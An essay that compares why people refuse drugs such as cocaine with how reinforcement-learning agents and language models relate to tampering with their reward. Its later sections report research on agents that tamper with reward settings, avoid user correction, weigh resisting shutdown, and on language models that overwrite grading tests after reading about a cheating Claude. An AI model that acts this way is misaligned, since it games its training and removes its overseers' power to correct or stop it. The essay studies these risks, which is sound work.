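The University of Michigan has surveyed American high school seniors every year since 1975 through a study called Monitoring the Future. The share who said they had used cocaine in the past year fell from about 13% in 1986 to about 3% in 1992. In June 1986, Len Bias, a college basketball star, died after taking cocaine, two days after the Boston Celtics drafted him. Between the 1986 and 1987 surveys, the share of seniors who saw "great risk" in trying cocaine once or twice rose from about a third to almost half.

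Few of those seniors can have learned about cocaine by using it that year, so second-hand information seems to have changed behaviour on a national scale. The researchers who ran the survey had already studied a similar decline in marijuana use. In *Explaining the Recent Decline in Marijuana Use*, Bachman, Johnston and colleagues (1988) considered whether young people had become more conservative in general or had changed their minds about marijuana in particular.

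Bachman, Johnston and O'Malley asked the same question about cocaine in *Explaining the recent decline in cocaine use among young adults* (1990), using surveys from 1976 to 1988. Seniors who skipped school, went out often or were less religious were much more likely to use cocaine. But these factors had not changed in a way that could explain the fall in use, whereas perceived risk and disapproval had. The researchers concluded that both reduce drug use.

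While cocaine use was dropping in the late 1980s, the share of seniors who said they could easily get the drug rose slightly and its price fell, as the survey's researchers note in a passage quoted by Drug Policy Facts. The drop therefore doesn't fit the main alternative explanation, that cocaine became harder to get or more expensive.

However, perceived risk, at least as measured by the "great risk" answer, cannot explain the whole fall. About two thirds of seniors did not give that answer in 1986. At most about 19% of this group used cocaine, even assuming that it included every user. By 1992 the group had shrunk to about 43% of seniors. If 19% of them had used cocaine, they would have made up 8% of all seniors, but only 3% of seniors used it. Use must therefore have fallen steeply even among students who didn't see great risk in trying cocaine. Some of them may have come to see moderate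 risk, had fewer friends who used it, or faced more disapproval.

It is also unclear whether perceived risk affects use or use affects perceived risk. Students who use a drug without coming to harm may lower their estimate of its risk, so a fall in use could raise the average estimate. The order of events for marijuana suggests this is not the full explanation. In the 1990s, perceived risk stopped falling among younger students a year or two before use stopped rising, and its later decline came before another rise in use, according to the survey's 2012 report, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Disapproval of Marijuana Use Among Youth in the US*. But a change that comes first is not always the cause, since news coverage could change beliefs quickly and behaviour more slowly through other channels.

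Other cases fit the theory less well. LSD use fell sharply in the early 2000s without a matching change in perceived risk or disapproval, probably because the drug became scarce. From the mid-2000s to the late 2010s, the share of seniors who saw great risk in regular marijuana use roughly halved, but the share who had used it in the past year rose by only a few percentage points.

Perceived risk and disapproval also tend to move together, which makes it hard to tell whether people avoid a drug because they have learned it is dangerous or because others disapprove of it. A student in 1987 might have learned from Bias's death that cocaine can kill a healthy athlete, or might have noticed that classmates no longer admired people who used it. The attitudes of a person's generation seem to matter in their own right, since disapproval among people born in the same years predicts marijuana use even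 after accounting for that person's own attitude.

When a drug becomes unpopular, fewer people suffer visibly from it, so younger people hear less about its dangers, see less risk in it and become more willing to try it. Eventually they relearn the dangers from casualties in their own generation. Johnston called this "generational forgetting". Cocaine use among high-school seniors roughly doubled between 1992 and 1999, from about 3% to 6%, but perceived risk fell by only a few percentage points, so forgetting can explain at most part of the rise. In 2024 only about 1% of seniors had used cocaine in the past year, so few can have seen its harms up close and, if the theory is right, their generation is poorly protected.

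### When warnings fail

If people avoid drugs because of what they hear, advertising the dangers should reduce drug use. The US Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004 on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which mainly targeted marijuana. Robert Hornik and colleagues (2008) evaluated it in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths*. They interviewed a nationally representative sample of people aged 9 to 18 in up to four rounds between late 1999 and mid-2004.

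About 94% of the young people surveyed recalled seeing anti-drug messages at least once a month, and a typical respondent recalled two or three a week. But those who saw more of them were no less likely to start using marijuana. In some analyses, seeing more of the campaign in one survey round was associated with weaker anti-drug attitudes or more marijuana use in a later one. Hornik and colleagues concluded that the campaign probably had no good effect on young people and may have had a bad one.

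Almost everyone had seen the advertisements, so the evaluators had to compare people who saw many with people who saw few, and adjust for other differences between them. This method could miss a small benefit that everyone shared. The review *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms* summarises a separate study of the campaign's advertisements, which followed 2,993 adolescents for a year. Among those who had already used cannabis, liking the advertisements more was associated with using less cannabis later. There was no significant association among those who had never used it, who are the relevant group here.

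The campaign's failure does not refute Bachman's explanation of the fall in cocaine use, because beliefs about risk may influence drug use even if television advertisements rarely change them. By 1999, American teenagers had been hearing warnings about marijuana for years and probably learned little from another advertisement, whereas people learned something new about cocaine from Bias's death.

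A warning can also convey something its makers did not intend. Hornik and colleagues suggest that frequent advertisements against marijuana may have led young people to believe that many of their peers were using it. For someone who wants to fit in, that belief could make marijuana more attractive and make social disapproval seem less likely.

Exaggeration is another risk. After a British campaign against heroin in the 1980s, market researchers found that 95% of young people had heard of it, according to *Just say know*, a history of drug education in Britain. Respondents also said they were less likely to accept heroin from a friend, but more of them wrongly believed that heroin use inevitably leads to death.

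Such a belief may deter people until they meet evidence against it. Suppose a teenager is 80% confident in a warning that cocaine visibly ruins nine users in ten within a year. The alternative they consider is that it ruins one in twenty. They then learn that three friends have used it for a year with no obvious harm. The chance of this is 0.1³, or 0.001, if the warning is right, and 0.95³, or 0.857, if the alternative is right. Their confidence in the warning should fall to

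(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.857) ≈ 0.005

or about half a per cent. They may also stop believing the same source about other drugs. A warning that gave the risk as one in twenty, which is close to the actual rate of dependence in the first year, would have survived the same evidence.

Some campaigns appear to work. During Florida's "truth" campaign against tobacco, smoking among young people fell by 31% between 1998 and 2001, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*. After the campaign ended, it fell more slowly, by about 15% over the next three years. The slowdown is consistent with the campaign having had an effect, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that effect from other influences, such as prices.

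What people have already seen can also weaken a later warning. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* reports that monkeys that first watched a calm monkey with snakes learned little or no fear when they later watched a frightened one. A teenager who has watched an older brother use cocaine for a year without apparent trouble may be similarly hard to frighten. Written facts might not be enough to change that impression. In *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children*, reassuring written information did not stop children from learning fear from pictures of frightened faces. That experiment tested reassurance rather than warnings, and nobody knows whether a written warning does any better against the sight of friends enjoying themselves.

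## Which values judge the predicted outcome

Warnings and other people's troubles help a person predict what a drug would do to them. But two people with the same fully accurate prediction can still make opposite choices, because one may want as much reward as possible over the coming years, whatever its source, while the other may judge the drug by how it would affect the things they care about today.

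### A harmful drug and a harmless button

Suppose a person looks ten years ahead. If they abstain from a drug, they get a reward of 6 a year, or 60 in total. If they take it, they get 20 in the first year and then 2 a year, because by then they are dependent and have lost their job. Their total is then 20 + 9 × 2 = 38. Someone who wants the largest total will abstain, even if they know exactly how good the first year would be.

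Impatience reverses the choice. With a yearly discount factor of 0.5, each year counts half as much as the one before:

abstaining: 6 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … + 0.5⁹) ≈ 12

the drug: 20 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + … + 0.5⁹) ≈ 22

This person takes the drug. Taking it and abstaining have about equal value at a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward maximiser abstains only if its discount factor is higher.

The drug in this example could be replaced with a button that gives a reward of 20 every year. The button causes no illness or debt, and its effect never wears off. But it takes up the person's days, so they give up the work and friendships that would have brought them 6 a year. Over ten years, they get 200 with the button and 60 without it. The button gives more reward in every year, so a reward maximiser presses it at any discount factor.

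Someone else may judge by *present values*, meaning what they care about when they choose, before the button can change it. Suppose they care about their children and their work as a nurse. They correctly predict that they would feel wonderful on the button and never want to stop. But they would spend those ten years without their children or their nursing, so by their present values the button is worth 0 and ordinary life is worth 60, and they decline.

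Because cocaine is harmful, a patient reward maximiser and the nurse would both refuse it, so refusal doesn't reveal a person's motives. Accepting it doesn't reveal them either, since an impatient maximiser would take it, and so might someone whose present values include having a wild year. Only the harmless button distinguishes the two accounts, because it removes harm as a reason to refuse.

### Judging by what one cares about now

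Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, uses his present values to explain why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his world model that addiction would change his motives, so that he would no longer value his health or his relationships with his wife and other people close to him. He counts that change as a bad consequence because he values those things now.

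In 2011 Ring and Orseau showed that reinforcement learning agents will use a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent alter its own observations and so increase the reward it observes. Hibbard defended an alternative design that defines an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world. Such an agent can predict that the box would change only what it observes, so it has no reason to use the box. Hibbard adds that this works only if the model is accurate, since if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

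Turner and Byrnes reach a similar conclusion from how learning works. Turner's rubbish-collecting agent judges the idea of seizing the reward button by the motives it got from training, which are about rubbish. Byrnes argues from the value function, the whole set of a learner's value estimates. Taking an addictive drug updates this function so that the user wants more, but someone considering a first dose still judges the plan with the old one. Byrnes therefore thinks people can get hooked by trying a drug, but not just by understanding deeply how it works.

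*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* pictures a learner as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The demon compares how much the agent desired a situation with the reward that followed. If the agent gave the situation 10 points and the reward was −5, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable. Together they work as a reward maximiser. But the agent does the planning, using the desires it has at the time, while the demon knows nothing about the world and can only react to what has happened.

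Byrnes distinguishes between a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward if all else is equal, and a strong one, wanting only reward. He thinks almost everyone has the weak form and almost nobody has the strong one, if the drive amounts to a desire to feel good.

The button can show how much a weak drive matters. Suppose the nurse values each ordinary year at 6 for the children and the work, plus w for each unit of reward. An ordinary year is then worth 6 + 6w and a year on the button 20w. The nurse presses the button if

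20w > 6 + 6w

which means a w above about 0.43. If the button took no time and left the rest of life as it was, its 20 units of reward would come on top of the usual 6. A year with it would be worth 6 + 26w, and any w above zero would be enough. So a person who judges by present values can still enjoy dessert. They turn down a harmless pleasure only when it would cost them something they care about more.

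### Two objections

Seth Herd, whose research in cognitive neuroscience focused on dopamine, thinks that people do pursue reward, but badly. He notes that they use models for important decisions, so Turner's argument about model-free methods does not cover those decisions. He thinks people estimate future reward by imagining a few striking outcomes and roughly averaging them. Someone might turn down a lifetime of pleasure because they vividly imagine the grief of the people they would leave behind.

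Suppose a person who is offered the button pictures three scenes. They rate the first day at 20, a vaguely imagined later day at 8, and the moment their children find out at −40. The average is −4, below the 6 for ordinary life, so they refuse. A proper sum would weight the last scene as a single afternoon out of ten years. Herd expects more capable people to pursue reward more strictly, and expects the same of artificial agents that plan from a model. He is less sure that such agents would wirehead, because setting it up would take a lot of planning, and their other motives could influence their decision during that time.

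This explains refusal without any motive except reward. However, a bad estimate could explain almost any refusal unless someone specifies in advance which mistakes people make. Errors in imagining the high are one candidate, but they would also affect a person who judges by present values. Herd's view does have a testable implication: people should become more willing to press a harmless button as they think about it more clearly. If people judge by present values, clearer thinking should change their minds only if they had misunderstood the offer or their own values.

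A sceptical reader raised the other objection, mentioned earlier, in an online exchange with Byrnes. The reader argued that refusing cocaine shows people do not learn by reward alone, because evolution gave them their attachment to the real world. Byrnes, like Turner, draws the opposite conclusion.

The reader considered an agent that gets its reward when someone presses a button. A very simple agent would enjoy watching videos of the button being pressed. A smarter one would care about the actual button. An even smarter one would notice the wire running from the button to its own reward circuit, and might start to care about that. The reader doubted that anyone could train an agent to stop at caring about the button.

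Byrnes argues that the agent gets no reward after watching the video and so learns that it is not the real thing, much as a depressed woman who puts on her favourite jazz and feels nothing soon turns it off. The wire is a harder case because shorting it would deliver the reward, so experience would reinforce the choice. Byrnes's reply therefore depends on the agent not trying it. An agent that thinks the real button being pressed is the best thing in the world would see shorting the wire as destroying that thing, and as brainwashing itself not to care. In his view this is a value rather than a false belief, so learning more about wires would not correct it.

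Both accept that people refuse cocaine, so that fact cannot settle their dispute. Settling it would require finding out whether an artificial agent without evolved attachments can learn to care about the button and not the wire. Byrnes himself says nobody yet has a plan for a reward function that would make a superintelligent agent safe.

### The experience machine as a test

Nobody can offer people a real harmless button, so researchers have asked them about imaginary ones. The best known comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, who thinks and feels that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. The machine can supply any experience they want. In a later version, people enter it for life and forget having done so. Everyone else can enter too, so nobody needs to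 stay outside to help others.

Nozick used the experience machine to argue that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. The survey results are less clear than he expected. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes one of these scenarios in more detail, and also a study by Hindriks and Douven that compared the machine with a pill. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports results from the philosopher Felipe De Brigard, who reversed the question by telling people they were already in a machine and could leave.

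| What people imagined | Chose reality or refused the pill |
|---|---|
| An offer to enter Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| An offer to enter the machine (Hindriks and Douven) | 71% |
| An offer of an experience pill (Hindriks and Douven) | 47% |
| A stranger's choice, after half a life in the machine (Weijers) | 45% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown (De Brigard) | 54% |
| Already in the machine, really in prison (De Brigard) | 13% |
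| Already in the machine, really a rich artist in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |

In the first row, 66 of 79 students refused the machine, which looks like strong evidence against reward maximising. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that broke the rules of the story, such as a worry that the machine would fail. Without them, roughly three quarters of the remaining students still refused.

Some refused for moral reasons. One student wrote, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". Such answers are among the best evidence of which values people use to judge a choice, because the student is weighing the offer by something other than their own future pleasure. They could also be evidence for Herd, if the student was picturing how guilty they would feel. Philosophers who study well-being count these answers as mistakes, because the question was only about what would be best for the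 person choosing.

Silverstein, a defender of hedonism, gives a similar reply, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to live in the real world. Even if he is right about its origin, that desire may not be a desire for pleasure. In Byrnes's picture, reward also edits the agent's desires, but the agent ends up wanting friends or food. For refusals to count as reward maximising, people would have to expect more pleasure from staying outside than from plugging in, but in the story they would get less. The Encyclopedia treats a weaker version as plausible, in which people refuse partly to avoid the distress of plugging in, much as they avoid the dentist.

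De Brigard's results led many researchers to attribute the refusals to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Most people outside the machine don't want to enter it, but many of those told they are already inside want to stay. The 13% is weak evidence for this bias, because it comes from three of 24 people and almost anyone would prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. In the artist scenario, which is a better test, half the respondents would not give up their present life even for one that was both real and luxurious.

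This bias is a problem for Nozick, who wanted to show that people value reality, but less so for the idea that people judge by present values. Someone who learns that they have spent their whole life in a machine still loves the people they know there, and might never see them again after leaving. Smith, who criticised De Brigard's study for its small groups and sparse detail, found that this difference in how the scenarios treat relationships may exaggerate the apparent bias. If so, some of what looks like inertia may be attachment to particular people. The surveys do not show how much, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds aversion to risk as another explanation.

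The pill is closer to cocaine than the machine is, because it changes how a person feels but not what they perceive. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. This fits the formula with w, in which a much weaker desire for reward is enough for people to accept if the rest of their life can continue. So about half the respondents would accept a reward that a strict believer in present values might have expected them to decline. The others may have refused because they wanted their feelings to suit their circumstances, or because they were wary of pills.

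Answers also change when people decide for someone else. Weijers asked 82 students what a stranger named Boris should do for himself, after spending half his life in the machine and having most of his best experiences there. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Löhr tested whether professional philosophers avoid such inconsistencies and found them only slightly more consistent than other people.

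Herd could say that choosing for a stranger removes the vivid scenes and lets people weigh the outcomes properly. But these people also don't share the stranger's attachments and may not know what they are, so they may fall back on pleasure as something good for anyone. Both explanations predict more acceptance. Herd would have difficulty explaining the 45% who still chose reality for Boris, unless other distortions remained.

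These surveys are imperfect tests in other ways. The machine takes away contact with reality as well as supplying pleasure, so a refusal may be a response to either. Small changes in wording greatly affect the answers, and the choice of group may too. In the Niskanen Center's *Choosing the Experience Machine*, a teacher describes a class in which all but one student wanted to plug in for life. Smith also objected that people filling in a questionnaire do not face a real choice. Defenders of the surveys reply that calm respondents are better judges of what is valuable. That may be true, but it does not help predict what people would do if they could really plug in.

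Most people seem to value pleasure, but they also value other things, which sometimes outweigh it. Together, the results fit this view better than the idea that everyone tries to maximise future pleasure and calculates it correctly.

### When the agent can edit its reward function

The difference between maximising future reward and judging by present values has an exact counterpart in artificial agents. In the grid world described earlier, Everitt and colleagues rewarded an agent for pushing diamonds into a goal area and penalised it for rocks. In a second version, the agent can change what each object is worth. Its reward at each step is

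(diamond setting) × (diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting) × (rocks in the goal area)

where each setting is either +1 or −1. Two squares on the grid act as switches, and stepping on one flips the corresponding setting. Another square represents the user, who wants diamonds. If the agent passes over this square, the diamond setting becomes +1 and the rock setting −1. At the start the settings are the wrong way round, so the agent gets reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

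Suppose the agent can deliver one diamond and two rocks. If it visits the user and then delivers the diamond, it gets 1 per step. If it avoids the user and delivers the rocks, it gets 2. If it also makes both settings +1 and delivers everything, it gets 3. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, therefore has reason to tamper. Everitt and colleagues prove only that such an agent *may* have reason to, because one that already gets the maximum reward everywhere would gain nothing.

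The solution they examine goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent still predicts what each plan would lead to, but it scores the predictions with the reward function it has now. Let S(t) be the state of the grid at step t, Θ(t) the settings at that step, and k the present step. The two kinds of agent maximise

standard agent: the sum, over future steps t, of R(S(t); Θ(t))

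current-reward-function agent: the sum, over future steps t, of R(S(t); Θ(k))

An agent can flip a switch to change Θ(t) for later steps but not Θ(k), which is already fixed. Under the starting settings, a goal area with both rocks and the diamond is worth 2 − 1 = 1, while one with just the rocks is worth 2. The current-reward-function agent correctly predicts that it would receive 3 after tampering, but it values that outcome at 1. Since 1 is less than 2, it leaves the switches alone, as the nurse does with the button.

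An earlier paper by Everitt and others gave a similar result for agents that can modify themselves. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), that paper found that self-modification is harmless when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function (its rule for scoring outcomes), but dangerous when the agent is "hedonistic", meaning that it scores each future with the utility function it would have by then.

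An agent that scores outcomes with its current reward function could still tamper by feeding the function false observations, if the function scores what the agent observes. To prevent this, the function needs to score the predicted state of the world, as Hibbard proposed in his reply to the delusion box.

For an agent that does maximise future reward, tampering may be more like the button than the drug. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is the rational choice for such an agent, and that the agent would also have to stop people from switching it off. The risk of a shutdown corresponds to the drug's later harm. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 6 a year for honest work and 20 a year for tampering, but after the first year its operators may notice the tampering and shut it down. If p is the chance that they don't, the expected reward from tampering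 over ten years is 20 + 180p, which exceeds the 60 from honest work when p is above about 0.22. Below that, the agent works honestly because it predicts less total reward from tampering, just as a patient reward maximiser refuses cocaine, but it would start tampering once it could resist a shutdown.

### Why the same foresight resists correction

The current-reward-function agent leaves the switches alone, but their starting settings were wrong, and the agent has a reason to keep them that way. If it passes the user, it will later want diamonds and remove the rocks. Under its present settings, a goal area with only a diamond is worth −1, so an agent that foresees this change goes around the user and keeps collecting rocks.

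Hibbard refuses methamphetamine because his later self would act on different motives, and the agent avoids the user's correction for the same reason. *The Veto Variable* draws the worrying conclusion that if human enforcement keeps an agent from its goal, the agent has an incentive to change the enforcement process.

People protect some of their present values more than others. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. He expects an agent to sabotage the process that edits its desires unless it has come to like and endorse that process. A person who takes a trusted friend's advice but refuses cocaine accepts one source of change and rejects another. The formula for the current-reward-function agent does not distinguish between the two.

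Everitt and colleagues describe another version of the agent that does not resist correction. It plans as if it would always pursue its current reward function, even if the settings change, and has no reason to flip the switches or avoid the user. It sets out for the rocks, passes the user on the way, and then collects diamonds as its designers intended.

A person who planned like this would miss an important reason to refuse cocaine, the one Hibbard gives. They might worry about the price or their heart, but they would plan as if they would care about their family as much as before. An agent of this kind has no incentive to tamper with its reward function, but it also has no incentive to avoid accidents that would change it. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change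 it. Which design an engineer gets may depend on the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, may take them into account.

These results also assume that, in both designs, the reward settings do not affect the world directly and the present reward function depends only on the world, not on the settings themselves. The first condition might fail if other agents could read an agent's settings, because the agent could then gain their cooperation by changing them. The version that foresees its own changes also requires that the settings carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise it might change them just to learn something from the user's reaction.

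Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that can plan for corrections without resisting them. One approach treats the right reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid world, an agent built this way visits the user as soon as it can. It would not learn from a source it knew to be untrustworthy. Someone who thinks they may be wrong about what matters in life could likewise listen to a friend and still refuse cocaine, because a craving is poor evidence of what matters.

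This approach requires the designers to specify how the user's behaviour reflects what the user wants, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction. The agent may also interrogate the user by force to get more evidence. A second approach scores outcomes by the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. The designers then don't have to specify how to interpret the user, but the agent must accurately predict what would have happened under that policy.

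### Trying it once to find out

So far each agent has known what its reward is. An agent that has to learn this from experience may have a reason to tamper once, as an experiment.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. As with the diamonds and the program's output earlier, the agent cannot tell from experience without tampering whether its reward is the number on the box or the number that comes through the camera. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that no observation can refute the idea that the reward signal itself is what counts. This gives the agent a reason to intervene in how the reward reaches it.

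Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider what an agent would do about such uncertainty. The agent is Bayesian: it assigns a probability to each possible model of the world and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. In one model, its reward is the number someone types at a certain keyboard, while in another it is how satisfied the operators are. The two models predict different results if the agent takes over the keyboard.

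With the figures from the ten-year example, suppose that honest work brings 6 a year on either model. Taking over the keyboard brings 20 a year if the keyboard model is right and 0 if the satisfaction model is. The agent could tamper for one year and then continue or go back to work, depending on the result. If q is the probability of the keyboard model, this plan is worth

q × 200 + (1 − q) × (0 + 9 × 6)

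which is more than 60 when q is above about 0.04. Committing to ten years of tampering without a trial would make sense only if q were above 0.3. So even an agent that is 95% sure that tampering would bring nothing should try it once, provided the operators would let it go back to work. The model-free learner in the earlier example could switch after a single accidental dose, but this agent takes the first dose on purpose.

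A person who judges by present values has no such reason to experiment. The nurse already knows that the button would feel wonderful, and would not learn from trying it whether it is good for the children. The Bayesian agent, however, aims for whatever its reward turns out to be, so it benefits from tests that help it learn what the reward is.

Cohen and Hutter's remedy is to make the agent pessimistic. It ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β. It then scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, and picks the plan with the highest score.

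Suppose the keyboard model has a probability of 90%, the satisfaction model 8%, and everything else 2%. With β at 0.95, the agent keeps the first two models. The worst case for tampering is 0 and the worst case for work is 6, so the agent works. With β at 0.85, it keeps only the keyboard model and tampers. The remedy therefore prevents tampering only if the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the satisfaction model. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and inconclusive.

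They do prove a more general result. Take any event that has never happened, such as the agent's first act of tampering. For every such event, as long as it is not too complex to detect, the agent has a model in which the world works just as it really does until the event occurs, after which the reward is 0 forever. Nothing the agent has seen can count against this model, since the event has not happened. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the model, causing the event has a worst case of 0, and the agent will do something else or ask for help. The probability that it never causes the event for the first time is at least

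1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability it gave this model at the start. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.9999 guarantees a probability of at least 90%.

An agent this cautious would hardly explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who could be a human. The agent sometimes lets the mentor choose an action, especially when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. But computing its choices exactly is infeasible for any realistic set of world models. Its caution also applies to good surprises, so, like the rat that is wary of every new food, it will probably never be the first to do something harmless and useful.

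Pessimism also protects the agent only from unprecedented events. If the mentor takes over the keyboard once and nothing terrible happens, the model that predicted disaster is refuted, and the agent may do the same. A person who refuses cocaine only because something awful might happen is in a similar position after watching a friend take it safely. Hibbard would still have his reason for refusing methamphetamine after watching someone take it safely, because he already assumes that the drug works.

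## What reading about reward tampering does to a language model

Most people hear about cocaine long before anyone offers them any, and a language model similarly reads about reward tampering before it is trained with rewards. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet. In *post-training*, developers use rewards and example answers to turn it into an assistant. Before post-training begins, the model has already read textbooks on reinforcement learning, research papers about programs that cheat, and a lot of science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered a large set of training texts for discussion of AI and for sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, and flagged about 9% of the set.

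### Three things a text can teach

A language model can learn from a text that an action would raise its reward. For example, a programming manual might explain that ending a program early can stop its tests from running. Reading this adds a fact to the language model's world model, and how that fact affects behaviour depends on the language model's goals.

A model can also learn from texts that people condemn reward tampering, since most writing about it treats it as cheating or as a danger. A model that has learned to act as a decent assistant then has a reason to avoid tampering, just as the Vietnam veterans had a reason to avoid heroin when they expected their families to disapprove.

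Finally, a model can learn from a text that AI systems are expected to tamper. This may make it more likely to tamper, because pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and when it answers as an assistant, it is continuing a text about an AI. If the AIs it has read about usually tamper with their reward, tampering is a plausible continuation. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where a "misaligned" AI is one that acts against its developers' intentions. The American campaign against marijuana may have encouraged use in a similar way, if its advertisements led teenagers to think that their friends were using the drug.

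A single text can teach a language model how to tamper with reward, that tampering is wrong, and that machines do it. An example is a story in which a machine rewires its own reward circuit and its makers then destroy it.

### Turner's revision

Turner's 2022 argument depended partly on the order in which an agent learns things. He assumed that an agent early in training would not know what reward was, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. By the time the agent learned about reward, it would already have other motives. People seem to develop this way, since they care about their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

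In 2025, Turner withdrew this part of the argument for language models. He had pictured a robot whose trainer presses a button, and had not considered a system that has read about reinforcement learning before its first reward. Such a system can begin a task by thinking about which answer would score well. If that answer earns a reward, training can strengthen the thought along with the answer.

Reading can also matter by making an action more likely. The earlier policy-gradient learner, with a one-in-a-million chance of taking the drug in each episode, would probably never try it in 100,000 episodes. If reading about the drug raised that chance to one in ten thousand, the learner would have a more than 99.99% chance of trying it at least once, and the reward would then reinforce taking it.

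Turner gives two more reasons for thinking reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Models may learn the stereotype that smart AIs always want reward and apply it to themselves. They also adopt priorities easily, so a developer could probably produce a reward-seeker just by asking for one. He still predicts that ordinary reward training will not produce a reward optimizer, a model that reliably puts reward before the task.

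### Documents about a Claude that cheats

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reading about cheating makes a language model cheat. They had a language model write two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude exploits flaws in its reward whenever it can in one set and never does in the other. The sets contained 149.9 million and 92.3 million tokens (words and word fragments), respectively. The documents discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it.

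The researchers then trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other. They mainly tested the models with requests that invited corner-cutting, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone. Another model judged whether each answer cut corners, for example by playing down the phone's known faults.

| Model and behaviour | Before the documents | After "Claude always cheats" | After "Claude never cheats" |
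|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model, reasoning about getting reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about getting reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Haiku, trying to overwrite the tests | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Two of the smaller models, one for each set of documents, did not fit the pattern. The phone review is at most specification gaming, and some criteria were so loose that an honest answer could have met them.

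The test in the last row comes closest to tampering. Haiku had first gone through a short round of reward training that taught it only how to format its answers. It then saw the code that would grade its work, with comments explaining that a submission could replace the test function. Only the version that had read about a cheating Claude successfully replaced it, in 0.03% of cases. At that rate, a training run with 10,000 such answers would include about three successes, and each could earn a reward that made the next more likely.

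More realistic post-training removed most of the effect. Attempts to overwrite the tests fell to zero or nearly zero. The models that had read about a cheating Claude still showed slightly more reward hacking, although some of these differences may have been due to chance. The documents about an honest Claude still reduced reward hacking after post-training with rewards, but not after post-training on example conversations.

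A follow-up experiment suggests that training on helpful conversations had hidden some of the reading's influence without removing it. Hu and colleagues took models that rarely reasoned about reward after this training and put them in a simple environment that rewarded both proper solutions and cheating. All of them came to cheat more, but those that had read about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often. This fits Turner's revised view that text gives a model a thought, which reward later strengthens.

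Hu and colleagues present these results as preliminary. The models were trained on far more text about reward hacking, in a more concentrated form, than they would be in normal training. Training on the documents also made them somewhat less capable.

### Stories about good and bad AI

Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch to see how ordinary writing about AI affects them. Their four main models each had 6.9 billion parameters and read about 550 billion tokens. The models differed in what they read about AI. For two of them, added documents about AIs behaving well or badly in difficult situations made up about 1% of the text.

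The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read about AI | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
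|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary texts and bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary texts and good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had the largest effect, and it lasted through post-training. After the same post-training, and when told to be helpful and harmless, the model that had read them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read only ordinary texts. Good examples also worked better than reading very little about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and decides against it, whereas the filtered model had rarely seen such decisions.

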